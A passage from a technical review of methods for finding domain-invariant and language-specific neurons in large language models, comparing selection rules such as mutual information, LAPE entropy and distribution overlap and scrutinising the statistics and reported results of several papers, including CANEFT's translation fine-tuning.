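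Matching to equal numbers has no such bias from extra groups, but it discards examples, and those that remain may be unusual. For example, a 25-word subtitle is atypical, and an 8-word sentence from a legal text may be a heading. It is also important to check that the matching worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, which predicts binge drinking from brain scans, checks three ways of correcting for sex and recruitment site. One of its tests is whether the confounders alone can still predict drinking after the correction. The equivalent test here is to try to predict the domain from sentence length after matching.

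Matching on loss is riskier than matching on length, because loss depends partly on what the neuron does. If a neuron makes legal translation easier, law sentences with a low loss are often the ones where it helped most. Keeping only law sentences whose loss is as low as that of subtitles could then exaggerate the neuron's importance in law. A result that appears only after matching on loss is therefore not strong evidence.

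One can test whether any dependence remains by shuffling domain labels only within matched groups, so that a long sentence swaps labels only with other long sentences. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this test is valid when the confounder takes discrete values, such as "long" and "short". Groups that contain only one domain contribute nothing to the test.

Loss is continuous, which makes the problem harder. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes a theorem by Shah and Peters that if a test keeps false positives to 5% for every possible continuous distribution, it will detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Any useful test must therefore assume something about the data. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) discusses one such assumption, smoothness,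 which here would mean that sentences with nearly the same loss have nearly the same distribution of scores. Grouping sentences into narrow ranges of loss is then good enough.

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids groups by making some shuffles more likely than others. Applied to domain labels, the method would give a 25-word sentence the label "law" more often than "subtitles". It needs a good estimate of how likely each domain is at a given length and loss, and errors in that estimate can produce extra false positives. The same shuffled labels would work for every neuron, so the estimate is needed only once.

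### What the published studies controlled for

Jiang and colleagues do not describe any control for length, loss or prompt wording. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* selects the top 0.5% of neurons separately for each task, because a fixed threshold could depend on the task. This removes the effect of any factor that multiplies all of a task's scores equally, as in the example where every score tripled, but it does not remove effects of format or length that favour particular neurons.

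Armstrong and colleagues used segments of exactly 512 tokens when they compared languages, so segment length can't explain the dependence there. They also divided each neuron's average activity in a domain by its total over all domains. This puts quiet and active neurons on the same scale, but it doesn't correct for a domain in which every neuron is more active. If every neuron were three times as active in one of four domains as in each of the others, its share in that domain would be 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it were equally active in all four.

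Han and colleagues have the most careful controls of the four. They compare two versions of each problem that differ in one detail but have the same length, format and general complexity. They keep only problems the model solves in both versions. Average accuracy is similar across domains, from 81% to 85%. They also rescale the overlaps between tasks to remove differences in scale between domains.

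To check whether shared vocabulary explained their results, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that can represent the meanings of the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't distinguish the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the results, though GPT-2 may also represent the words' meanings less precisely. Many of the tasks kept their own prompt templates, so some of the overlap between similar tasks could still come from similar prompts.

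### Invariance depends on the domains tested

Even with perfect controls, a neuron's mutual information with domain depends on which domains the study compares. Neuron D in the earlier four-domain table scored high mostly in law and medicine. Its mutual information would be zero if the study compared only those two domains, and 0.531 bits if it compared only law and subtitles.

The number of domains matters too. Take neuron C from the same table, with a high score for 90% of law sentences and 10% of those in every other domain, and all domains equally common:

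| Domains in the comparison | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Law and one other | 0.531 |
| Law and three others | 0.412 |
| Law and nine others | 0.211 |

The neuron is the same in each row, but its mutual information falls by more than half because law makes up less of the data. A cutoff chosen for four domains therefore can't simply be reused for ten.

Using the same method, Armstrong and colleagues found strongly selective neurons for languages but none for academic subjects, which shows how much the choice of domains matters. They tested only four broad subject groups and acknowledge that a finer division might give a different result.

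In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) criticize LAPE, a method that looks for neurons active in only a few of the languages tested, because its results depend on which languages are tested. To avoid this, they score each neuron separately in each language, by how often its activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold. Their formula takes that percentile from the same neuron in the same language, which would give every neuron a score of 10%, so the threshold presumably comes from a wider distribution, as their description suggests. The two methods selected largely different neurons. A separate score for each language can show that a neuron is highly active in that language, but showing that it is *specific* to that language still requires comparison with other languages.

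Adding more domains helps only if they differ in the right ways. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines a training method meant to rely only on features that relate to the answer the same way in every environment, the paper's term for a domain. In its example, one feature is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, while another is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. A simplified version of the method relies too heavily on the second feature, no matter how many environments are added where that feature is wrong less than 28% of the time. When looking for domain-invariant neurons, adding one very different domain would probably be more informative than adding a fifth or sixth collection of formal documents.

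CANEFT's held-out domains could provide such a test. Jiang and colleagues measured translation quality there but didn't report the selected neurons' importance scores. One could also leave out each training domain in turn, select neurons using the others, and check whether those neurons' scores have the same distribution in the left-out domain as in the rest.

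## Which neurons count as important in every domain?

At least six rules besides mutual information sort neurons by their behaviour across domains or languages. Some use importance scores, while others use only activations.

Neurons A to D from the four-domain example show how the rules differ. A scores high on 90% of examples in every domain, and B on none. C scores high on 90% of law examples and 10% of examples in the other domains. D scores high on 90% of law and medicine examples and 10% of IT and subtitle examples. The table uses these shares as importance and, for entropy, as activation rates. A neuron is in a domain's top set if its share there is above 50%.

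| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean importance | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Minimum importance | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number of top sets, out of four | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2 | undefined | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.531 |

### The mean and the minimum

Xie and colleagues select "general" neurons by their mean importance across language pairs:

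I(i) = (1/M) × Σ Θᵐ(i)

Θᵐ(i) is neuron i's average importance score for language pair m, and M is the number of pairs. The researchers rank neurons within each module, such as the feed-forward network of one layer, to avoid comparing raw scores from different layers. They label the top 90% in each module as general neurons. They tried shares from 80% to 95% and chose 90% for its translation quality.

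They then assign each remaining neuron to particular language pairs, using a threshold based on its own highest score:

λ(i) = k × max over m of Θᵐ(i)

The neuron belongs to every pair for which its importance is above λ(i), with k set to 0.7. When the model trains on a pair or translates it, the system sets all neurons to zero except those assigned to that pair and the general neurons, which it never switches off.

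With a 90% cutoff, calling a neuron general is a weak claim, because about 413,000 feed-forward neurons would qualify in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The mean also lets high importance in one domain make up for low importance in the others. C has a mean of 0.3, the same as a neuron that scores high on 30% of examples in every domain. With raw scores, domains with longer or harder sentences would also affect the mean more.

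The threshold for the other 10% is a better test of whether a neuron is equally important everywhere. Under this threshold, a neuron belongs to every domain only if its lowest importance is more than 70% of its highest. A's threshold is 0.63, so A would belong to all four domains. C would belong only to law, and D to law and medicine. Neuron E from the earlier example has an importance of 0.95 in law and medicine and 0.6 in the other two domains. It would not belong to every domain, because 0.6 is only 63% of 0.95. Xie and colleagues never check their general neurons this way.

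A more direct rule is to rank neurons by their lowest importance in any domain:

min over d of Θᵈ(i)

The minimum score across domains is the closest match to importance in every domain, and it separates A from C and D by a wide margin. It doesn't test whether importance is independent of domain, since E, with a minimum of 0.6, would rank above a neuron that scores 0.55 in all of them.

The minimum rule requires scores that are comparable across domains. If scores are generally higher in law than in subtitles, the rule will mostly pick the neurons that matter most for subtitles, unless ranks replace the raw scores.

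Sampling error also lowers the minimum, because the rule uses the lowest estimate across domains. With 50 examples per domain, a neuron with a true share of 0.9 in every domain has an average minimum of about 0.86, and one with a true share of 0.5 in every domain has an average minimum of about 0.43. The gap grows with the number of domains, so a minimum over ten domains isn't comparable with one over four.

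### Intersecting the top sets

Another common approach is to list the most important neurons in each domain and keep those on every list:

S = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ T_K

T_d is the set of neurons ranked in the top share q for domain d, and K is the number of domains. Selecting the neurons that are in all K sets is the minimum rule applied to ranks, because a neuron is in every set exactly when its worst rank is within the cutoff. In the example, only neuron A is in all four sets.

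Some lists have no fixed size. As a baseline, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) lists every neuron whose activation is above zero in every sentence of a language. These lists are large and overlap between languages. They also tend to shrink as the dataset grows. A neuron with an independent 99% chance of being active in each sentence has a 37% chance of being listed with 100 sentences, but only a 0.004% chance with 1,000.

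If the lists were random and independent, a neuron would be on all K of them with probability qᴷ. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore N × qᴷ for a model with N neurons, and the Jaccard overlap of two lists is about q/(2 − q). For the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, chance alone gives:

| Share listed per domain | On two given lists | On all four lists | Jaccard overlap of two lists |
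|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 1,147 | 2.9 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 4,588 | 46 | 0.053 |
| 90% | 371,589 | 300,987 | 0.82 |

If the four lists were random and each held 1% of the neurons, even one neuron on all four would be surprising. Two random lists that each hold 90% of the neurons have a Jaccard overlap of 0.82, so a high overlap between lists this long is not evidence of shared neurons.

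Random selection from the whole model is usually too easy a baseline to beat. Suppose scores are much larger in two of the 32 layers, and each domain's top 1% comes entirely from those two layers. Each list then contains 16% of the neurons in those layers, and about 19 neurons would appear on all four lists by chance, compared with 0.005 if the lists were drawn from the whole model. Drawing the random lists with the same number of neurons from each layer as the real ones corrects for this, but not for individual neurons whose activations are large on any text.

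Zhou and colleagues found that the important neurons identified from two samples of the same domain overlap by only 61 to 67%, so a 60% overlap between law and medicine would be close to the most one could expect.

This instability makes strict intersections miss many shared neurons. If a neuron that belongs on every list has an 80% chance of making each one, independently, it will be on all four lists only 41% of the time, and on all seven in a seven-domain study 21% of the time. Accepting neurons on at least three of four lists raises the 41% to 82%. If each list contains 1% of neurons, this looser rule would add only about two neurons by chance. But neurons important in exactly three domains would also qualify, so the fourth domain would need a separate check on new examples.

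### Entropy of activation rates

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which many later studies of language neurons use. It works as follows:

1. For each language k, find the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Call this rate r_k.
2. Divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages, so that the results add up to 1. Call these p_k.
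3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p_k × log p_k.

The entropy is highest when the rates are all equal and zero when the neuron is active in only one language. Tang and colleagues treat neurons with low entropy as language-specific. C's rates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 normalize to 0.75 and three values of 0.083, which gives an entropy of 1.21 bits. D's normalize to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives 1.47 bits. C has the lowest entropy and so counts as the most specific neuron, although D has the highest mutual information with the domain.

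They disagree because entropy uses only the examples where the neuron is active. For K equally common domains and a score that is either high or low, mutual information is

I = P(high) × [log K − H(high)] + P(low) × [log K − H(low)]

H(high) is the entropy of the domain among high-scoring examples, which is the LAPE value if "high" means "active". H(low) is the same for low-scoring examples. A high score from C is strong evidence for law and provides 0.79 bits about the domain. But C has high scores for only 30% of examples, and a low score provides 0.25 bits, so the average is 0.41 bits. For D, a high or low score provides 0.53 bits.

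Entropy is therefore better for finding neurons that serve one domain, while mutual information is better for detecting dependence of any kind. However, entropy ignores how often the neuron is active. If all of C's rates were 100 times lower, its entropy would still be 1.21 bits, but its mutual information would fall from 0.412 to 0.002 bits.

Tang and colleagues therefore exclude neurons that are rarely active. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes the filter as removing a neuron unless its activation for at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activations. This threshold can be high. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, reports a rate of 0.554 for Llama-3.1-8B. At that threshold, the filter would remove a neuron active on half of all Python tokens and on nothing else, even though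 its entropy would be zero, the most specific value possible. The paper warns that LAPE's results depend heavily on such thresholds.

"Language-specific" neurons can also include ones shared by several languages. The usual cutoff keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a shared neuron can have low enough entropy to qualify.

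In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) adapted LAPE to domains. They studied two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, in five domains: everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in each module, then assigned each neuron to every domain where its activation rate passed a threshold. In LLaVA-NeXT, the five domain lists have 7,082 entries in total, but 1% of the model's neurons is only about 4,550, so many of these "domain-specific" neurons must be on more than one list.

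The entropy formula printed by Huo and colleagues mistakenly uses the original rates instead of the normalized ones, which add up to 1. This would change the ranking. In the four-domain example, the entropy would be 0.55 bits for A, 0 for B, 1.13 for C and 0.94 for D. B, which is never active, and A, which is equally active everywhere, would then be the most domain-specific neurons. Huo and colleagues almost certainly used the normalized rates, because they explain why normalization is necessary just before the formula.

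Deactivating the selected neurons had mixed effects. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on remote sensing fell from 42.5% to 38.5%, and the document score fell from 59.2 to 57.0. The medical result barely changed, and the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Something else in the evaluation, such as randomness in the generated answers, seems a more likely cause of that rise than the deactivation. The driving score was also 24.2 when Huo and colleagues deactivated only neurons in the projector, the layer that passes image features to the language model, even though this changed the model's final hidden state by 0.0%.

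Reversing LAPE to look for high entropy would not be enough to find domain-invariant neurons. A neuron active on 0.1% of tokens in every domain has the same entropy as neuron A, 2 bits. To exclude it, the activity filter would have to apply in every domain instead of at least one, which is the minimum rule again. Even then, a neuron could pass with an activation around 1 in law and around 3 in subtitles, because its activation rate would be 100% in both and its entropy would be as high as possible.

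### Overlap of whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing all of a neuron's activation values, including negative ones. The overlap between two languages k and k′ is

S(k, k′) = ∫ min[ p_k(v), p_k′(v) ] dv

Here p_k(v) is the distribution of the neuron's activation v in language k. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. To estimate the distributions, the researchers build a histogram from 100,000 tokens per language, with 400 bins covering three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's overall mean.

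The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between languages in different groups is as low as possible. If that overlap is at or below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, the method selects the neuron and labels it with the languages in the smaller group.

With high and low as the only two values, C's overlap between law and any other domain is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. D has the same overlap between its two pairs of domains, so the method would select both neurons and rank them equally. But it could not label D, because its two groups of domains are the same size. Such a tie is possible with four domains but not with the seven languages in the study.

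The researchers tested their neurons by replacing each activation with the neuron's average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss on the neuron's own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as with LAPE, and on a set of translated sentences 5.4 times as much. The increase in loss on other languages was close to zero. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised loss only about 1% as much, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the result.

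The choice of replacement matters. This one suits neurons whose average differs between languages, which are the ones the method selects. When the researchers instead set activations to zero, as LAPE studies usually do, the method's advantage on Wikipedia fell from 4.9 to about 2.4 times, measured as damage per neuron and averaged over the seven languages as before. Total damage was then slightly higher for LAPE, which had selected 4,587 neurons against the method's 2,972.

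English accounts for much of the difference. LAPE found 61 English neurons, and replacing their activations raised the loss on English by 0.004. The new method found 188, and replacing their activations raised the loss by 1.47. About 70% of these 188 have a negative average activation on English text, so a method that counts only positive activations can easily miss them. Setting these neurons to zero did little damage because their activations on English are already close to zero.

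LAPE also depends on where in the neuron it is measured. It normally uses the gate's output, which is positive about 25% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, with clear differences between languages. Once that output is multiplied by the up projection, the average rate is within 0.002 of 50% in every layer, and the entropy carries little information. When the researchers selected neurons from these products, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the new method. An importance score based on a neuron's full activation uses the same product, so adding a LAPE-style filter to it would be a poor idea.

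The choice of distance measure between distributions made little difference. When the researchers replaced the overlap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information when the two languages are equally common, the new list of neurons had a Jaccard similarity of 0.95 with the original. Selecting neurons for high mutual information therefore gives almost the same list as a method designed to find *language-specific* neurons. This raises doubts about CANEFT, where Jiang and colleagues select neurons by maximizing mutual information and describe them as domain-invariant. The comparison is indirect, because the language study calculates the divergence between pairs of languages instead of all seven at once, and uses activations instead of importance scores.

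Measures that depend on the size of the activations gave different lists. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another, gave a list with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.47 with the original, because it ranks neurons with large variance first. The number of bins hardly mattered. Any number from 50 to 800 gave an overlap of at least 0.996 with the 400-bin list, and ten bins gave 0.92. The number of bins might matter more for importance scores because they have heavy tails.

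A neuron that this method rejects may not be invariant. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in law, 0.4 to 1.4 in medicine, 0.8 to 1.8 in IT and 1.2 to 2.2 in subtitles. Neighbouring ranges overlap by 0.6, so any division of the four domains into two groups leaves an overlap of at least 0.6. The method therefore rejects the neuron, even though law and subtitles have no values in common.

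A search for invariant neurons should instead require the lowest overlap between any two domains to be high. This minimum is 0 for the neuron above, 0.2 for C and D, 0.65 for E, and 1 for A and B. Also requiring a high minimum importance would exclude B, so the search would select A.

### Matching signs

Yan and colleagues explicitly set out to find domain-invariant neurons with their method, DIN-Retrieval. They work with dimensions of the hidden state and compare two domains, a source with worked examples and a target without them. For each dimension, they compute

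z_S = (m_S − μ) / σ and z_T = (m_T − μ) / σ

m_S and m_T are the dimension's average activations in the source and target, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over both datasets together. The rule selects a dimension if z_S and z_T are both above a threshold τ or both below −τ. The idea is that an invariant dimension should depart from its normal level in the same direction in both domains.

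As noted earlier, no dimension can pass this test as published. A little algebra shows that this holds for any threshold of zero or more. If a share w of the examples comes from the source, the pooled mean is μ = w × m_S + (1 − w) × m_T. Subtracting μ from both sides and dividing by σ gives

w × z_S + (1 − w) × z_T = 0

Both weights are positive, so the two z-scores must have opposite signs or both be zero. For example, if the averages are 2 and 4 and σ is 2, the z-scores are −0.5 and +0.5 when the datasets are equally large, and −0.1 and +0.9 when 90% of the examples come from the source. A dimension with the same average in both domains is what the method should find, but it also fails because both its z-scores are zero.

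Yan and colleagues pruned the selected dimensions and used them to retrieve examples, so their experiments can't have used this rule with a threshold of zero or more. They don't give a value for τ, but their paper links to an implementation where readers can check what they ran.

A negative threshold would select some dimensions, but it would create another problem. With τ at −0.5, a dimension passes if both z-scores are above −0.5 or both are below 0.5, which is easy for dimensions with similar averages in the two domains. If too many pass, the method keeps those with the largest |z_S| + |z_T|, up to a limit. Yan and colleagues tried limits from 3% to 10% of the dimensions, which is 122 to 409 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Because the z-scores have opposite signs, their combined size is

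|z_S| + |z_T| = |m_S − m_T| / σ

This is the gap between the two domain averages, so among the dimensions that pass, the method would keep those that differ *most* between domains. Antverg and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, without dividing by σ, to find neurons that reveal the domain.

Taking μ and σ from a third collection of text would fix the sign problem, because both domain averages could then lie on the same side of the mean, but the rule would still test invariance only loosely. For example, a dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in that collection would pass with τ at 0.5 if it averaged 3 in mathematics and 1 in logic, despite being three times as active in mathematics. The rule would also need a separate measure of importance, since a dimension can be strongly active in both domains without affecting the answer in either.

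## What happened when the selected neurons were put to use?

Fine-tuning the neurons that CANEFT selects gave better translations, on average, than any rival method in all six comparisons (three language models, each translating into English from German and from Chinese). It also did far better than fine-tuning random neurons. Another study used selected neurons to choose examples for a prompt, and a third used them to divide a translation model between languages. Both had smaller gains. A fourth study improved its models by deleting the most influential neurons.

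### CANEFT's translation results

Jiang and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,000 sentence pairs to select 1% of the neurons and 2,000 of those pairs to fine-tune them. Most of the rivals trained on all 10,000 pairs:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight.
- LoRA comes in two versions, one for the whole model and one for only the feed-forward layers. DoRA is a variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately.
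- LLaMA Pro inserts two new transformer blocks and trains only those.

Two other competing methods fine-tuned 1% of the existing neurons, as CANEFT does, on the same 2,000 pairs. One chose neurons with low activation entropy (LAPE), and the other chose them at random.

These are the BLEU scores for Llama-3.1-8B from German to English. None of the methods trained on the Koran.

| | IT | Law | Medicine | Subtitles | Koran | Average |
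|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.1 | 38.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 19.3 | 39.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 56.3 | 51.4 | 42.1 | 21.0 | 43.6 |
| LoRA | 45.8 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 39.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 46.2 | 42.9 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 18.1 | 38.7 |
| Random neurons | 41.7 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 20.6 | 38.6 |
| CANEFT | 54.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 20.9 | 45.0 |

CANEFT was the only method in the table that improved on the untuned model in all five domains. Full fine-tuning scored 5.4 points higher than CANEFT on law, but it did worse than the untuned model on IT and subtitles. Law was also CANEFT's weakest domain relative to its rivals in the other two models, where it came third behind full fine-tuning and LLaMA Pro, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as best or second-best across all models and domains.

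LoRA, its feed-forward version, DoRA and LLaMA Pro all lost between 8.7 and 9.8 points on subtitles, which is odd because subtitles were part of their training data. Jiang and colleagues blame interference between domains. That may be right, but too high a learning rate or too many training steps could do the same damage. They don't report either setting, or say whether they tuned the rival methods. These methods were also trained on five times as many examples, which gave them more opportunity to drift from a model that was already good at subtitles. A LoRA run on the same 2,000 pairs would have helped separate these explanations. For now, the fairest comparisons are with LAPE and random neurons.

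The averages for all three models follow the same pattern:

| Model and source language | Untuned | Random neurons | Best rival | CANEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, German | 32.8 | 28.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 39.3 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, German | 42.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, Chinese | 19.3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 23.1 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 27.1 |
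| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese | 25.8 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 29.6 |

The best rival was full fine-tuning in every row except Llama-2-7B from Chinese, where it was DoRA. CANEFT's lead over the best rival ranges from 0.7 to 2.0 points, and its lead over random neurons from 3.3 to 11.6. (Its five German scores for Llama-2-7B actually average 41.1, not the 40.5 in the paper, so that lead should be larger.)

Jiang and colleagues report no random seeds, error bars or significance tests. The lead over the best rival is unlikely to be pure luck, since it appeared in all six comparisons, but a single lead of 0.7 points could easily disappear in a second run. The lead over random neurons is too large for chance to be a serious worry.

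A model can gain BLEU points just by learning a domain's stock phrases. The paper also reports COMET, a quality estimate from a trained neural network, in a version that compares the translation with the source sentence without using a reference translation. For Llama-3.1-8B translating from German, COMET averaged 84.5 for the untuned model, 84.7 after full fine-tuning, 83.5 with random neurons and 86.4 with CANEFT. CANEFT's gain therefore appears in COMET as well as BLEU, while full fine-tuning barely raised the COMET score.

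BLEU and COMET sometimes give sharply different results. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B raised BLEU on law by 17.9 points but left COMET unchanged at 82.8, which suggests that the model mostly learned how legal translators phrase things. Training random neurons in the same model cut BLEU on IT from 38.7 to 25.5 but raised COMET from 81.8 to 84.1. The 11.6-point BLEU lead over random neurons therefore probably overstates the difference in quality.

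### Domains that CANEFT did not train on

If the selected neurons serve every domain, tuning them should also help in new domains. The Koran results for Llama-3.1-8B are weak evidence of this. CANEFT scored 20.9, full fine-tuning 21.0 and tuning random neurons 20.6, so the choice of neurons barely mattered. It mattered more in the other two models, where CANEFT beat random neurons by 4.6 points (Llama-2-7B) and 3.9 points (Qwen2.5-7B). Full fine-tuning beat CANEFT by 1.3 points in Llama-2-7B.

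The Chinese results are more favourable. On science and microblogs, the two unseen domains, CANEFT beat full fine-tuning in all three models by 1.5 to 2.7 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 18.9 and 22.1, against 14.2 and 15.0 for random neurons. Compared with the strongest rival in each case, CANEFT ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.6 points better.

Even a clear gain in a new domain wouldn't show that the neurons are domain-invariant. All the domains in a comparison share a language pair, and probably most of the prompt. Fine-tuning could, for example, teach the model to return only the translation, which would raise BLEU in every domain regardless of how the neurons behaved before training.

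### Which step produces the gain?

Jiang and colleagues removed each of the two selection steps in turn, using Llama-3.1-8B and the four German domains from the training data. The averages below combine those results with the ones above:

| Neurons trained | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 44.3 |
| Random 1% | 43.2 |
| Top 1% by importance alone | 43.4 |
| Top 1% by mutual information, no importance filter | 45.0 |
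| CANEFT, with both steps | 51.1 |

Selecting neurons by importance alone does no better than random selection and slightly worse than leaving the model untuned. Adding the mutual information step raises the average by 7.7 points. This gain seems to require both steps, because mutual information alone improves on the untuned model by only 0.7 points.

However, the importance-only scores for IT, medicine and subtitles (46.2, 44.9 and 41.8) are identical to those of the LAPE neurons in the main results, and the score for law (40.6) is identical to that of the random neurons. Four exact matches look much more like a copying error than a coincidence. If so, nobody outside the project knows how well importance alone performs, and the 7.7 points can't be credited to mutual information.

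The main results contain another suspicious repetition. LLaMA Pro's six BLEU and COMET scores for education, spoken language and theses are identical in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the untuned models differ by 3.5 to 5 BLEU points in those domains. This affects only one competing method, but it is a reason to rerun the experiments from the published code.

Even if the importance-only row is correct, the gain doesn't show that the neurons are invariant, because there was no control group of neurons with low mutual information. The random control's neurons are also spread evenly across layers and projections, while CANEFT picks mostly from the lower and middle layers and from the gate and up projections. A control with as many random neurons from each layer and projection as CANEFT selects would show how much of the advantage comes from location alone.

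The comparison with LAPE has a similar weakness, because LAPE had no importance filter. Its neurons averaged 44.0 on the four seen domains, only a point below those chosen by mutual information without the filter, and most of CANEFT's 7.1-point lead over LAPE appears once the filter is added. LAPE's poor results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that training domain-specific neurons causes overfitting. A fair test would give LAPE the same filter.

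Two further analyses in the paper add less than they seem to. In one, fine-tuning changed the weights of the selected neurons more than those of random neurons, at every depth and in all three projections. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected neurons have more potential for adaptation. But the importance score is partly a gradient, and gradients determine how far training moves the weights, so selecting neurons by that score would tend to favor those whose weights change more.

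The other analysis varied the share of neurons from 0.25% to 1.5%. BLEU rose by three to six points on IT and law, levelled off beyond 0.75%, and fell in most domains beyond 1.25%. The paper's explanation is that the most informative neurons run out. Overfitting would produce much the same curve, since a larger share means fitting more weights to 2,000 examples. Testing random neurons over the same range could distinguish the two explanations.

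### How many weights does CANEFT train?

CANEFT trains 146 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, which is hard to reconcile with selecting 1% of the neurons. Each feed-forward layer contains 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights, for a total of about 5.6 billion over 32 layers. One percent of that is about 56 million, whereas 146 million is about 2.6% of the feed-forward weights and 1.8% of the whole model.

The unusual way of counting neurons doesn't explain the difference. Under this count, a neuron in the gate or up projection has 4,096 weights, and one in the down projection has 14,336. The total would come close to 150 million only if nearly all the selected neurons were in the down projection, but the paper's maps show few there, so the total should be below 56 million. Either the share was larger than 1% or the parameter count is wrong.

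The paper lists the same 146 million trained weights for random and LAPE neurons, so those comparisons may still be fair. The count weakens the efficiency claim more, because LoRA trained 42 million weights in the same model, less than a third as many. CANEFT's advantage over LoRA is that it adds no new parameters.

### Choosing examples for a prompt

Yan and colleagues used their domain-invariant neurons, which here are dimensions of the hidden state, to choose examples for prompts, without changing any weights. For a logic question, their method, DIN-Retrieval, finds mathematics problems that produce similar values on the selected neurons. It adds the two best matches to the prompt with worked solutions, and a penalty makes it less likely to choose two that are nearly the same. The published rule for selecting neurons can't select any, so the results below concern whatever rule the code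 applies.

Before testing retrieval, the researchers checked whether the selected dimensions matter to the model. They pruned these dimensions from each of the last six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as predictions get worse. Pruning them from the sixth-last layer raised perplexity by 7.99%. Pruning the same number of random dimensions raised it by 0.07% on average over 300 trials.

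That looks like a hundredfold difference, but the p-value, 0.0332, is much less impressive. It equals 10/301, which the (b + 1)/(m + 1) formula gives when nine of the 300 random sets, about one in 33, do at least as much damage as the selected one. So most random sets did almost nothing, but a few were as harmful as the selected dimensions. The p-value would also fail a Bonferroni correction for six layers, which requires a value below about 0.0083.

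A single dimension may have caused nearly all the damage. The best retrieval results came from selecting 3% of the dimensions. If the pruned sets were that size, any given dimension would appear in about nine of the 300 random sets, which is the number that did serious harm. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but pruning all the selected dimensions except the most damaging one would be an easy way to check it. If the damage vanished, it would have come from one vital dimension rather than a group of domain-invariant ones.

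The retrieval experiments used three datasets: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and FOLIO and PrOntoQA, which test logic. Nine models from 7 to 32 billion parameters answered questions with and without retrieved examples. The average gain over having no examples depends heavily on the direction of transfer:

| Examples from | Questions from | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
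| GSM8K | FOLIO | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | PrOntoQA | 0.6 |
| FOLIO | GSM8K | 0.3 |
| PrOntoQA | GSM8K | 0.1 |

Of the 36 combinations of model and direction, 24 improved, 4 stayed the same and 8 got worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 7.0 points in the GSM8K-to-FOLIO direction and fell slightly in the other three.

The paper reports each model's accuracy on GSM8K without examples twice, once for each source of examples. The source can't matter when there are no examples, so any difference between the two figures is noise. They differ by 0.5 points on average and by as much as 1.2. The gains of 0.3 and 0.1 on GSM8K are too small to distinguish from this noise.

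The best evidence for the selection itself comes from a comparison with random dimensions, which Yan and colleagues ran for GSM8K to FOLIO in four models:

| Model | No examples | Random dimensions | Selected dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

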